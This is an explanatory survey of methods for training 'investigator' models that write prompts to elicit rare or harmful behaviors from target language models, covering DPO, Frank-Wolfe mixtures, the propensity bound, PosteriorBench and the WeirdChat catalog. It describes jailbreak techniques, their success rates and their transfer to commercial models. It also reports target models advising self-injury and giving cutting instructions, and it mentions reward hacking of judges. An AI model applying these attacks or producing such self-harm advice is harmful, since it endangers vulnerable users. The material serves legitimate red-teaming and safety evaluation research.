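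*β* controls how far the investigator can move. If *β* is 1, *σ* reaches 0.9 once the odds of the winner against the loser have grown ninefold. If *β* is 0.1, the odds have to grow by a factor of 9^10, about 3.5 billion, so training keeps pushing in the same direction for much longer. After each update the investigator writes new prompts and the process repeats, because the old pairs soon stop resembling what the investigator writes.

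DPO makes the SFT investigator reliable, raising its success rate on the harmful sentences from 2.6% to 98.8%. But it often causes mode collapse, in which nearly all the prompts follow the same strategy. In some runs, the investigator mostly wrote instructions for the target to repeat the desired response. In an example from Li and colleagues, the response was a phrase about an "inexhaustible source of magic", and the investigator wrote an instruction to repeat those words.

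The formula for the best possible investigator helps explain this. DPO approximately optimizes the objective 𝓛 with both weights equal to *β*, so its ideal solution is proportional to *pₘ(x) pₘ(y | x)*^(1/*β*). Suppose a repetition prompt has a log prior of −50, mostly because it contains the whole response, and a log likelihood of 0. A natural lead-in to the response has a log prior of −30 and a log likelihood of −10. With *β* = 1, the totals are −50 and −40, so the natural prompt scores higher. With *β* = 0.1, the log likelihood counts ten times as much, so the totals become −50 and −130 and the repetition prompt scores higher. Raising *β* would help with diversity, but it would also keep the investigator closer to the reference model and make it less effective.

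When Li and colleagues continued DPO for many rounds on the harmful sentences, the success measures first rose and then sometimes fell sharply, and the investigator began to write gibberish. They attribute this to training on prompts that had become too similar.

### Stage three: penalizing prompts that earlier rounds favor

The third stage separates diversity from fluency by giving them different weights. It trains a series of investigators, *q*⁽¹⁾, *q*⁽²⁾ and so on, each with DPO and each starting again from the SFT model. The first receives the usual reward. Each later one receives a lower reward for prompts that the combined earlier investigators would be likely to write:

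$$r_i(x, y) = \log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p^{(i-1)}(x \mid y), \qquad \lambda = \beta_1 - \beta_2$$

The combined model is a mixture, which the researchers update after every round:

$$p^{(i)} = \Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{i}\Big)\, p^{(i-1)} + \tfrac{1}{i}\, q^{(i)}$$

After four rounds, each investigator makes up a quarter of the mixture. To draw a prompt, a tester picks one investigator at random and samples from it.

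Li and colleagues show that this is a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an optimization method from 1956. Frank-Wolfe replaces a difficult objective with a linear approximation at the current solution, solves that easier problem, and moves the current solution part of the way toward the result. Here, approximating the entropy term this way gives the penalty, and mixing in the new investigator is the partial move.

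In this example with invented numbers, three equally fluent types of prompt can lead to the same response. *β₁* is 0.6 and *β₂* is 0.1, so *λ* is 0.5.

| Type of prompt | Log likelihood of the response | Round 1 share | Round 2 reward | Round 2 share | Round 3 reward | Round 3 share | Share of the mixture after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for repetition | −0.1 | 99.99% | −0.1 | about 0% | 0.2 | about 0% | 33% |
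| Starts a passage that the response continues | −1.0 | 0.01% | 3.5 | about 0% | 3.8 | about 100% | 33% |
| Lists the topics first | −1.5 | 0.0001% | 5.5 | about 100% | −1.2 | about 0% | 33% |

In round 1, DPO puts almost all the probability on repetition prompts, although the other two types also work fairly well. In round 2, the repetition prompts gain almost nothing from the penalty term because their probability is near 1, so its logarithm is near zero. The topic list has a log probability of −14, which adds 7 to its reward, so the second investigator switches to it. The passage to be continued is then the only type still rare in the mixture, and the third investigator finds it.

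In round 4 repetition would have the highest reward again, so the split would not stay equal. Over many rounds the shares would approach 76%, 17% and 7%, the values that the formula for *p\** gives. This mixture gives more weight to prompts that work well but still includes the others.

Real investigator models change more gradually than this. In the experiments on harmful text, the final DPO model of a round sometimes had such low entropy that penalizing its prompts ruled out very little. The researchers instead penalized prompts from the second of 15 DPO iterations, which used a similar strategy with more variation.

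### Turning a rubric into a string

With a rubric, there is no single response whose likelihood could serve as the reward. Li and colleagues solve this in two steps. The first model, *q*, writes a response that would satisfy the rubric. The second, the investigator from the string setting, writes a prompt that leads the target to that response. Write *r* for the event that a response gets the desired answer under the rubric. Because the judge's verdict depends on the response, the posterior over prompts splits into two parts:

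$$p(x \mid r) = \sum_{y} \underbrace{p(y \mid r)}_{\text{first model}} \; \underbrace{p(x \mid y)}_{\text{second model}}$$

The first model goes through the same three stages of training. To create the reversed examples, the researchers take a response from the target, ask GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write a question about it, and have the judge answer the question. The model then learns to produce the response from the question and answer. Next, the researchers train it with DPO and Frank-Wolfe, using the judge's log probability for the desired answer as the reward. The responses it writes become the strings for the second model.

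The researchers also tried training on the judge's score for the target's actual response, without choosing a response first. In a comparison on ordinary chat prompts, this one-step version averaged −1.13, the same as SFT alone. The two-step version averaged −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 of the original prompts from which the rubrics came. The two-step version probably did better because *pₘ(y | x)* can guide training even when no prompt works yet.

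Eliciting an exact response is a stricter goal than satisfying the rubric. At the end, the target receives only the prompt, and the judge scores whatever response the target gives, so a prompt can succeed without producing the planned response.

### Recovering ordinary web text

The simplest test uses responses for which a working prompt certainly exists. Li and colleagues took 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and had the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, which has no chat training, continue them. The investigator was given only a continuation and had to produce a text that would lead to it. They trained it on a million pairs in reverse order, with the continuation before the passage, then on 25,000 more continuations without the passages, and tested it on 4,096 continuations.

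| Investigator | Average log likelihood | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| Mixture of all four | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The log likelihoods are presumably averages per token. If so, the best prompt gave a typical response token a probability of about 43% with SFT, 54% with DPO and 59% with the mixture.

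DPO cut the entropy by more than half. For a description of the red panda, the DPO investigator's prompt contained most of the description, while the third round's prompt opened like a news report about research on the species. The mixture has a worse average than DPO because it includes the weaker rounds, but its best prompt is better. A tester would want this, since testers usually write many prompts and keep the one that works. The table doesn't include scores for the original web passages, so we can't tell how close the investigator came to them.

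Most of the benefit comes early. In a nine-round run, likelihood and fluency fell in the second round, when the penalty first applied, then recovered and changed little after about the fourth.

### Harmful strings and harmful requests

The next experiments use AdvBench, a 2023 benchmark from the creators of GCG. One part contains 574 harmful sentences, such as threats, and an attempt succeeds if the target's greedy response exactly matches the sentence. The other part contains requests that a chat model should refuse, and Li and colleagues used 50 of them. For these, the investigator tried to elicit the opening of a compliant answer. The reward included a judge model's score so that a compliant opening followed by harmless text would earn less. The investigator wrote 25 prompts for each item, and the researchers kept the one that gave the desired text the highest likelihood.

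The table shows success rates for these tasks and for the two rubric tasks, with Llama-3.1 8B as the target.

| Task | Test items | SFT | DPO | Mixture of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful strings | 574 | 2.6% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Harmful requests | 50 | 42% | 98% | 98% |
| Common misconceptions | 3,600 | 81.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| Aberrant behaviors | 3,804 | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

DPO produced almost all of the gain in success rate on harmful text. Frank-Wolfe didn't raise the rate there but added variety. The later rounds alone succeeded on 95% to 98% of the strings and 80% to 88% of the requests. The reported entropy rose from 0.107 for DPO to 3.416 for the mixture on strings, and from 0.299 to 2.079 on requests. These entropy figures need some caution because the entropy of an equal mixture of four models can exceed their average entropy by at most the logarithm of 4, about 1.39,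 and both mixtures exceed it by more. The researchers must have measured the mixtures differently from the individual rounds, or included other models in them.

All the example prompts that the paper prints for the exact-string task contain the harmful sentence, so the 98.8% success rate mainly measures how readily the target repeats text.

The requests are a better test because the target has to supply harmful content of its own. The paper's headline success rate for the DPO investigator is 100%, but it gives 98% elsewhere, a difference of one request out of 50. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT-4-based grader sometimes counts harmless responses as successes, but they kept it so that other researchers could compare results.

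The paper's two versions describe this result differently. Li and colleagues claim 100% "on a subset of AdvBench" in the preprint's abstract but leave out the word "subset" in the ICML abstract, which makes the test sound larger than it was. The hallucination rate is 85% in both versions. They also emphasize the Bayesian interpretation more in the ICML abstract, where they describe investigators that emulate the posterior distribution, than in the preprint, where they call the method "similar to amortized Bayesian inference".

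The comparison with GCG is weak. The preprint says the investigators significantly outperform GCG, which succeeded on 57% of strings and 56% of requests. But those numbers come from attacks on Llama 2 with different test items, and a note in the paper says they are not directly comparable. Another published method, Adaptive Attacks, also reached 100% on the requests, although with longer prompts.

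It is also uncertain how well the investigator handles new behaviors. The researchers created 5,000 training items for DPO by repeatedly showing a language model random items from the test set and asking for similar ones. The test items have no answers that the investigator could have seen, but some training items could be close variants of them. The results show that one investigator can cover many behaviors of a familiar kind, but they are weaker evidence that it would work on an unfamiliar kind without more training.

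Even an investigator with one billion parameters reached 100% on the strings and 84% on the requests against the 8-billion-parameter target. All the experiments ran on a single machine with eight data-center GPUs.

### Trying the prompts on other models

Li and colleagues also sent the prompts written for Llama-3.1 8B to larger models from 2024. The last column gives results for an investigator whose first training stage used the synthetic UltraChat prompts instead of real user messages.

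| Model that received the prompts | Harmful strings | Harmful requests | Harmful requests, UltraChat investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B (original target) | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, prompt as system message | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, prompt as user message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

The prompts carried over well to a larger Llama model, but much less to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. WildChat may contain attacks that users wrote against chatbots, so the researchers compared it with UltraChat to control for this. With UltraChat, almost all of the transfer to the OpenAI and Anthropic models disappeared, so such attacks probably explain much of the investigator's success on those models. Switching to UltraChat made no difference on the original target, so the training method doesn't need human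 attacks when it can train against the model it is testing.

### Common misconceptions and aberrant behaviors

The misconceptions come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. For each question, the researchers took an incorrect answer and wrote a rubric for judging whether a response supports it. A question counts as a success if the target model supports the incorrect answer in response to at least one of 25 prompts.

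SFT alone succeeded on 81.7% of the items, so the next two stages together added only 3.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues report a rate of 93% when they combine three rounds, but this uses 75 attempts per item instead of 25, and more attempts would raise any method's rate. The average judge score for the mixture was −2.612, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 7% for the desired answer, so many of the successes probably depend on one good prompt among 25.

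The two printed examples differ in quality. In one, the investigator asked a reasonable question about how matadors provoke bulls, without mentioning color, and the target wrongly replied that the color of the cape stimulates the bull to charge. In the other, the prompt was a first-person account of turning into a vampire after a bite, and the target continued the story and explained the transformation. The judge counted this as support for the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires, though most readers would call it fiction.

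For aberrant behaviors, the researchers used GPT-4o to extract symptom descriptions from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. They had in mind cases such as the Bing chatbot that expressed attachment to a journalist in 2023. The question in a typical rubric is whether the response suggests intrusive thoughts that the speaker tries to suppress through repetitive actions.

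DPO raised the success rate from 75.5% to 80.6%, and Frank-Wolfe added almost nothing. The printed examples also cast doubt on what these successes mean. All four prompts ask the target to continue or rewrite a passage in the voice of someone who can't throw things away. (The paper labels the intended behavior as skin picking, presumably by mistake.) A model that complies is writing in character as instructed, so its response doesn't show that it has this tendency when a user asks for something else. The rubric covers only the response, so the reward doesn't discourage prompts that ask for the behavior directly.

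### Reverse language models and curiosity-driven auditing

Two other groups trained models to search for prompts in different ways. In 2023, Pfau, Infanger and colleagues presented *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models* at a workshop of the NeurIPS conference. A reverse language model trains on text from right to left and predicts each token from those that follow it:

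$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n)$$

Given a toxic sentence, a reverse model can generate text likely to come before it. Pfau and colleagues used a reverse model with 160 million parameters to guide a beam search, which builds prompts one token at a time and keeps several of the best partial ones. Their prompts gave toxic continuations a higher probability than GCG's did on a target of the same size, and transferred better to Llama 2. While a reverse model learns what tends to precede a passage in text generally, Li and colleagues use SFT to train a model on what precedes it for one particular target, then use DPO to correct the prompts that fail.

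*BayesPrompt* (2026) uses a reverse model that is trained separately on reversed text and has its own internal representations. *LEDOM* (2025) describes a risk of reverse models. One produced harmful text from a prompt that would trigger the safeguards of ordinary models. Safety training for left-to-right generation doesn't carry over to right-to-left generation.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, trained a prompt writer that needs only the target's text output, which ARCA and the investigators can't work with during their search or training. The prompt writer is GPT-2, with only its last two layers open to training. Its reward has three parts:

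$$\max_{\pi} \; J_{\text{audit}} + \lambda_I\, J_{\text{novelty}} - \lambda_{KL}\, J_{KL}$$

The first part measures success, the second rewards tokens unlike those in earlier prompts, and the third keeps the model close to its original state. The novelty reward gives the model something to learn from before it has any success. Zheng and colleagues derive it from the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which is also the source of the investigators' penalty, but they apply it to single tokens rather than whole prompts.

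The tasks follow the ARCA study in eliciting senators' names and toxic completions about public figures. On Llama-3-8B, CALM reached a success rate of 50% on toxic completions after about 10,000 queries and over 80% after about 15,000, well above two earlier reinforcement learning methods. But CALM shares some of ARCA's weaknesses. Several of its printed prompts already describe the named person as accused or convicted of something, and some for senators' names are gibberish. Each model is trained for a single objective, so a new behavior requires a new training run. Zheng and colleagues consider the prompt writer's small size a limitation and expect a stronger one to do better.

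### Single prompts and language-model judges

The main limitation of the investigator paper is that each investigator writes only one prompt. It can't ask a follow-up question, change its approach after a refusal or build up a situation over several messages. Li and colleagues expect later investigators to hold conversations, use tools and reason before they write, as a human tester would.

They also warn about reward hacking, in which training finds prompts that score well without eliciting the intended behavior, and report some cases with their language-model judges. They suggest giving judges access to tools or databases, and expect less reward hacking in areas such as mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

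The training also requires the probability that the target assigns to a chosen response. Developers can compute this for their own models, and anyone can for open-weight models, but most commercial interfaces don't provide it. In the experiments, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore received only prompts that the investigator had learned to write for Llama.

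## Giving the investigator a signal when the behavior almost never appears

Li and colleagues rewarded their investigators for raising the probability of one response, which they or another model had written in advance. A more direct approach is to let the target respond, have a judge score the response against the rubric, and use reinforcement learning (RL) to train the investigator to produce high-scoring prompts more often. This optimizes what a tester cares about, and nobody has to guess how the target would word the behavior. But when the behavior is rare, nearly every score is zero, so the investigator has almost nothing to learn from.

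Transluce addressed this problem in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, a June 2025 report by Neil Chowdhury, Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Johnson. Their method takes responses from a second source that readily shows the behavior, then calculates how likely the target model is to give the same responses. The result is the propensity bound (PRBO), a lower bound on how often and how strongly the target shows the behavior on a given prompt. It can distinguish a bad prompt from a slightly better one even when ordinary sampling would score both zero.

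### Why training stalls on zeros

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, trained investigators with an RL algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The investigator *π_θ* writes a group of *G* prompts, the target responds once to each, and the algorithm converts the judge's scores *r*₁ to *r_G* into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

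Here *r̄* is the group's average score and *σᵣ* is its standard deviation. Leaving out some refinements, each update moves the investigator's weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_i)$$

This makes prompts with positive advantages more probable and prompts with negative advantages less probable. If every score is zero, each equals the average, so all the advantages are zero. (Implementations usually add a small constant to *σᵣ* to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The scores then don't change the weights, and the only remaining influence is a penalty that pulls the investigator back toward its original state.

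An occasional success is of limited help because it may be due to chance. Suppose a group has 64 prompts, all with the same low elicitation probability, and one happens to succeed. That prompt gets an advantage of 7.9 and the other 63 get −0.13 each, so the update strongly favors a prompt that was no better than the rest.

Training on an exact string avoids this problem. The propensity bound does too, but it covers many different responses instead of one.

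### Rewriting the expected score

Let *q(y | x)* be a proposal distribution, a source of responses that shows the behavior more readily than the target does. A simple example is the target itself with an added instruction to show the behavior. If the score *S* is never negative, multiplying and dividing by *q* turns the target's expected score into an average over the proposal's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[S(x,y)] = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\, \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, S(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, S(x,y)\right]$$

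Statisticians call this importance sampling. A response with a probability of 0.1 under the proposal and 0.00001 under the target has a ratio of 0.0001, which multiplies its score. The proposal supplies examples of the behavior, and the ratio corrects for how much more often it produces them than the target does. If the proposal never produces some of the responses that show the behavior, the average on the right is too small, which is acceptable for a lower bound.

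This average would be an unstable reward. The ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so two responses to the same prompt can easily have ratios that differ by a factor of a million. The estimate then depends mostly on whether the sample includes one of the few responses with a large ratio.

Taking logarithms makes these differences much smaller. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

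$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[S] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log S(x,y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big]$$

For example, the average of 1 and 100 is 50.5, but averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result gives 10, their geometric mean. The two averages are equal only when all the numbers are the same.

### An example with ten responses

Suppose ten responses show the behavior, each scores 1, and the proposal produces each with probability 0.1. The table shows two ways the target's probabilities could be distributed. All the numbers are invented.

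| | Proposal | Target, even case | Ratio | Target, uneven case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine responses | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| The tenth response | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.000091 | 0.00091 |
| True elicitation probability | | 0.0001 | | 0.0001 | |
| Propensity bound | | 0.0001 | | about 0.000016 | |

In the even case, all ten ratios are 0.0001, so their geometric mean equals the true value. In the uneven case, the target's probabilities still add up to 0.0001, but nine of the ratios are ten times smaller. These pull the geometric mean down, so the bound is too low by a factor of about six.

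The uneven case also shows why importance sampling alone is noisy. If we average the ratios from ten samples, the tenth response is missing about 35% of the time, and the estimate is then 0.00001, a tenth of the true value. If that response appears twice, the estimate is 0.00019.

In the uneven case, a different proposal would make the bound exact. If it gave the tenth response a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, every ratio would be 0.0001.

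### Responses that score zero

In this example, every response from the proposal showed the behavior. Real proposals sometimes produce responses that don't, and because the logarithm of a zero score is minus infinity, one such response would make the whole average useless.

If the behavior is either present or absent, the tester can average over only the responses that show it. Let *p(B)* and *q(B)* be the probabilities that a response from the target and from the proposal shows the behavior, and let *q_B* be the distribution of the proposal's successful responses. Then

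$$\log p(B) \;\geq\; \log q(B) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_B}\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big]$$

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) credits the June 2025 report with this score. Suppose a tester draws 16 responses from the proposal and four show the behavior, with log ratios of −8, −9, −9 and −10. The first term is log(4/16), or −1.4, and the second is −9. The total of −10.4 corresponds to an elicitation probability of about 0.00003.

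With only four successes, this figure is a rough estimate of the bound and could by luck exceed the true value. Testers who keep the highest-scoring of many proposals are especially likely to pick one whose estimate is too high. Xun and colleagues therefore use a version that moves each proposal's average log ratio toward the average for all proposals, with the strongest adjustment for those with few successes. Of four ways to choose between proposals, this one worked best.

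Many judges grade responses on a scale, which is where the "how strongly" in the definition comes in. Burzyński and colleagues calculate the reward for one response from the proposal as

$$\lambda S(x,y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)$$

The score enters directly, multiplied by a constant *λ*, so a score of zero causes no trouble. Applying Jensen's inequality to *e*^(*λS*) instead of *S* gives the quantity that this reward bounds:

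$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[e^{\lambda S}\big] \;\geq\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[S] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the average reward. It is high when the proposal's responses both score well and are close to what the target would have written.

If *λ* is too small, training can push the investigator away from the behavior. Suppose a prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the proposal always shows the behavior in the same ways as the target. If *S* is 1 for a success, the average reward is *λ* − 9.2. On a second prompt, the proposal might give only the target's ordinary harmless responses, for an average reward of 0. The first prompt has the higher reward when *λ* = 15 (5.8) but the lower reward when *λ* = 5 (−4.2), in which case training favors the second prompt.

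String elicitation is a special case of this reward. If the proposal always produces one fixed string with a score of 1, then log *q* is zero and the reward becomes log *p(y | x)* plus a constant, the reward that Li and colleagues used.

### What makes a proposal good

For a behavior that is either present or absent, the gap between the bound and the true value has an exact formula:

$$\log q(B) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_B}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right] = \log p(B) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_B\,\|\,p_B\big)$$

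Here *p_B* is the distribution of the target's responses that show the behavior. The bound is exact when the proposal's successful responses also follow *p_B*. The proposal's success rate doesn't affect the gap, although a higher rate wastes fewer samples.

This divergence depends only on responses the proposal gives, so unrealistic responses affect the bound much more than missing ones do. Suppose the target shows a behavior in two equally common forms and the proposal produces only one of them. The bound is then half the true value, which is a small error when the rates of two behaviors may differ by a factor of a thousand.

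Now suppose the target shows the behavior in one form, with a total probability of 0.0001. The proposal produces that form half the time and otherwise produces a form whose probability under the target is only 10^−12. The ratios of the target's probability to the proposal's are 0.0002 and 2 × 10^−12, and their geometric mean is 2 × 10^−8. The bound is now too low by a factor of 5,000, even though half of the proposal's responses were realistic.

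Longer responses make this harder. If the proposal's tokens are on average 5% more probable under the proposal than under the target, the log ratio over 300 tokens is about −15, and the response's score is multiplied by less than a millionth. Some mismatch is unavoidable because the proposal has to make the behavior more likely. Ideally, it would do so at the few tokens where the response turns toward the behavior and match the target everywhere else.

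### How close existing proposals come

PosteriorBench tests methods for building such proposals. Xun and colleagues chose 20 short messages from real users and sampled 50 million responses to each from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model. They limited the responses to 50 tokens and chose behaviors that a simple text search can detect, such as profanity, Chinese characters, mentions of goblins and a word repeated three times in a row. The billion responses let them measure rates down to about 1 in 100,000 and collect true examples of each behavior for comparison. To pass, a proposal had to show the behavior at least 10% of the time.

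On one of the 21 tasks, the user asks what a phrase means and the behavior is profanity, which appears in about 1 in 18,000 of the model's responses. For each of three proposals, the table gives the divergence that determines the gap and the factor by which the bound would fall short of the true rate.

| Proposal | KL(*q_B* ‖ *p_B*) | Shortfall of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| The model, fine-tuned on its own profane responses | 4.3 | about 74 times |
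| The model with the best of many system prompts | 25.2 | about 90 billion times |
| The model with a steering vector | 47.3 | about 3 × 10^20 times |

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push the model toward some trait. Only the first proposal gives a bound that is a useful estimate of the rate. The others readily produce profanity, but in responses that the original model would almost never write. The example from the steering vector soon turns into meaningless strings of letters.

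The best proposal is also the hardest to build, because fine-tuning a model on its own examples of a rare behavior requires finding those examples first, which is the problem the proposal was supposed to solve. Across all the tasks, system prompts and steering vectors stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model, while fine-tuning needed about a million to catch up. Xun and colleagues also adapted four published training methods and tested one more variant, but none clearly did better than this simple fine-tuning. They conclude that no method they tested is both efficient and faithful to the target.

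Two changes that take little compute gave better proposals. The first uses a mixture of several system prompts instead of only the best one. This covers more of the ways the target shows the behavior, but leaves KL(*q_B* ‖ *p_B*) about the same, so the bound would hardly change. The second, which should improve the bound more, blends the proposal's predictions with the target's for the first part of the response, then samples the rest from the target alone. Those later tokens have a ratio of 1, so they add nothing to the log ratio, however long the response is.

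The results were similar on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, although Xun and colleagues tested only system prompts and steering vectors at that size. They also tested two behaviors that need a judge model, using full-length responses from the small model, and every method did worse on these than on the main benchmark. One of the two was direct encouragement of suicide, which occurred in about 1 in 4,500 responses to the chosen prompt. Even an explicit instruction to show this behavior, the simplest kind of proposal, never reached the required 10%.

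A bound that is far too low can still be a good reward, because training only needs the reward to rank prompts correctly. Suppose one prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and another has 1 in 10,000. If the divergence is 10 for both, the second prompt's bound is still 100 times higher. But if the divergence is 10 for the first and 16 for the second, the first gets the higher reward even though it elicits the behavior a hundred times less often. So for training, keeping the divergence about the same across prompts matters more than making it small. PosteriorBench doesn't measure this consistency, because it builds a new proposal for each prompt. An investigator writes new prompts at every training step, which leaves little time to tune a proposal to each one.

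### Why the method needs token probabilities

To calculate the reward, the tester needs *p(y | x)* and *q(y | x)* for each response the proposal generates. Like the earlier investigators, the method therefore works only on open-weight models or for developers testing their own models. An interface that reports probabilities only for text it generates isn't enough, because the target didn't write these responses.

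Unlike ARCA, the method doesn't need gradients from the target. It also doesn't need the target to generate anything during training, because the proposal generates all the responses. The judge can be any model, because only its scores enter the reward.

The proposal must also give the probability of each response, which rules out some convenient sources. A person could write very realistic examples of a behavior, but nobody can say how likely that person was to write each one.

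### What the June 2025 investigators found

Transluce described each behavior with criteria in ordinary language, then used RL to train investigators to write realistic prompts, with the propensity bound guiding the search. It ran the investigators against Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 from Meta, Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba, and DeepSeek-V3, all open-weight models already in use when Transluce published its report.

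In her talk, Schwettmann describes a separate tool, Docent, that turns an informal description of a behavior into a detailed rubric, which experts can review. The investigator takes a rubric as input.

Prompts must be required to be realistic because the propensity bound measures only how the target responds to a prompt, regardless of how plausible the prompt is. A prompt that orders the target to show the behavior would often score very well, since it makes the target act much like a proposal given the same instruction. The earlier investigator paper included the prompt's probability as ordinary text in its objective. Training with the propensity bound needs similar pressure toward plausible prompts, or it will reward investigators for finding blunt requests.

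The investigators found model behaviors that Transluce hadn't known about, including encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. In one case Schwettmann describes, the investigator wrote as an anxious, depressed user asking what to do at a very dark moment, and Qwen recommended self-injury. She says the smoother reward from a separate proposal model made it possible to learn behaviors this rare.

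This result is more worrying than most of the successes in the earlier investigator paper because the user asks for help and the harmful suggestion comes from the target. In the earlier paper, the prompts often contained the harmful text or asked the target to play a character. However, this is a single example that Transluce chose to present.

Schwettmann mentions some early follow-up work that varies the features of such prompts in a controlled way to see how each affects the response.

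### Training on one behavior and on several

According to Transluce's *Research*, the lab published another report in September 2025 on using investigators to get past the safety training of frontier models. In October 2026, Burzyński and colleagues independently tested the propensity bound. They found that it mostly failed when they trained an investigator on a single behavior, but gave the best results on held-out behaviors when they trained on several at once.

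| Average success rate on held-out behaviors | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |
| Curriculum, from easier to harder versions of the target | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Direct training on the judge's score | 7.0% | 56.4% |

On the second target, direct training did almost as well as the propensity bound, possibly because a set of related behaviors usually includes some easy ones. These produce nonzero scores early on, and what the investigator learns from them may help with the harder ones. Transluce had suggested this in its September 2025 report. On the first target, two of the three direct training runs stayed at essentially zero, as one would expect if an investigator has to find its first successes by luck.

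The failures on single behaviors are harder to explain, since the propensity bound is supposed to help most when successes are rare. Burzyński and colleagues were surprised by them and used four times as many prompts per update in one of the failing cases, but all three runs still failed. The failures may be partly due to their choice of proposal, which strongly affects the reward and differed from the one in Transluce's September report.

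## A catalog of unexpected behaviors in open-weight models

An investigator trained to elicit one behavior, or a family of related ones, can't reveal problems of a different kind. On July 21, 2026, Transluce released WeirdChat, a public catalog that covers a much wider range of behaviors. It contains more than 1,300 patterns that automated searches found in open-weight models, from making up a name for the user to encouraging self-harm.

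The catalog consists of over 175,000 annotated transcripts, each containing a single user prompt and a target model's response. Chowdhury and colleagues grouped similar prompts into about 1,300 patterns, with an average of about 135 transcripts per pattern. Two very different prompts can lead to the same behavior and end up in separate patterns, so the number of distinct behaviors is probably well below 1,300.

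The six targets were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Google's Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

### Searching for many behaviors

Strange behavior by deployed models often makes the news, as when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but Chowdhury and colleagues note that such reports are mostly scattered and anecdotal. People also collect cases by hand. For example, *rare llm behaviours*, a list on the forum LessWrong, notes that several GPT-5 models tend to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The list's author would like to turn it into a reproducible evaluation but hasn't had time. Hand-collected lists also depend on somebody noticing the behavior, often after many people have started using the model.

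Li and colleagues fixed each behavior in advance and measured how often their investigators could elicit it. The WeirdChat researchers also searched for particular behaviors, each described in a rubric, but they did this for many behaviors and published what they found. Failed searches, which lower the success rate that Li and colleagues report, add no entries to WeirdChat.

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for harm to users, inappropriate or illicit behavior, misrepresentation of the model's own actions, harmful or illegal advice, and misinformation. These categories are loose, and one of the highlighted entries, a reply in the wrong language, doesn't clearly belong to any of them. Still, every search needs a rubric, so the catalog is unlikely to include a behavior unless it resembles something the researchers thought to describe.

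### From a prompt to a catalog entry

In one entry, a user politely asked for a ritual to seal a promise with a friend, and Nemotron 3 Ultra gave detailed instructions for the two of them to cut themselves. The user asked for something physical and permanent, but matching tattoos would have satisfied the request.

Chowdhury and colleagues used two kinds of search to find prompts like this. The black-box search generates many prompts, sends them to the target and scores the responses. Suppose one generated prompt in 1,000 leads to self-harm advice 5% of the time, and the rest never do. If the search tests 100,000 prompts once each, about 100 of them can work and about five will, which is enough to start an entry. If those 100 prompts each worked only once in 100,000 responses, the search would almost certainly find nothing.

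The white-box search uses the target's internals to evolve prompts toward the behavior. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a large-scale evolutionary search. Such a search generally scores a pool of candidates, discards the weakest, creates variations of the others and repeats. The score must be able to rank candidates even when the target almost never shows the behavior.

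This score was probably a version of the propensity bound, because Xun and colleagues credit WeirdChat with the luck-adjusted version that worked best in their tests. If a candidate's proposal distribution produces *h* successful responses with an average log ratio of *ℓ̄*, the adjusted average is

$$\tilde{\ell} = \frac{h\,\bar{\ell} + \kappa\,\mu}{h + \kappa}$$

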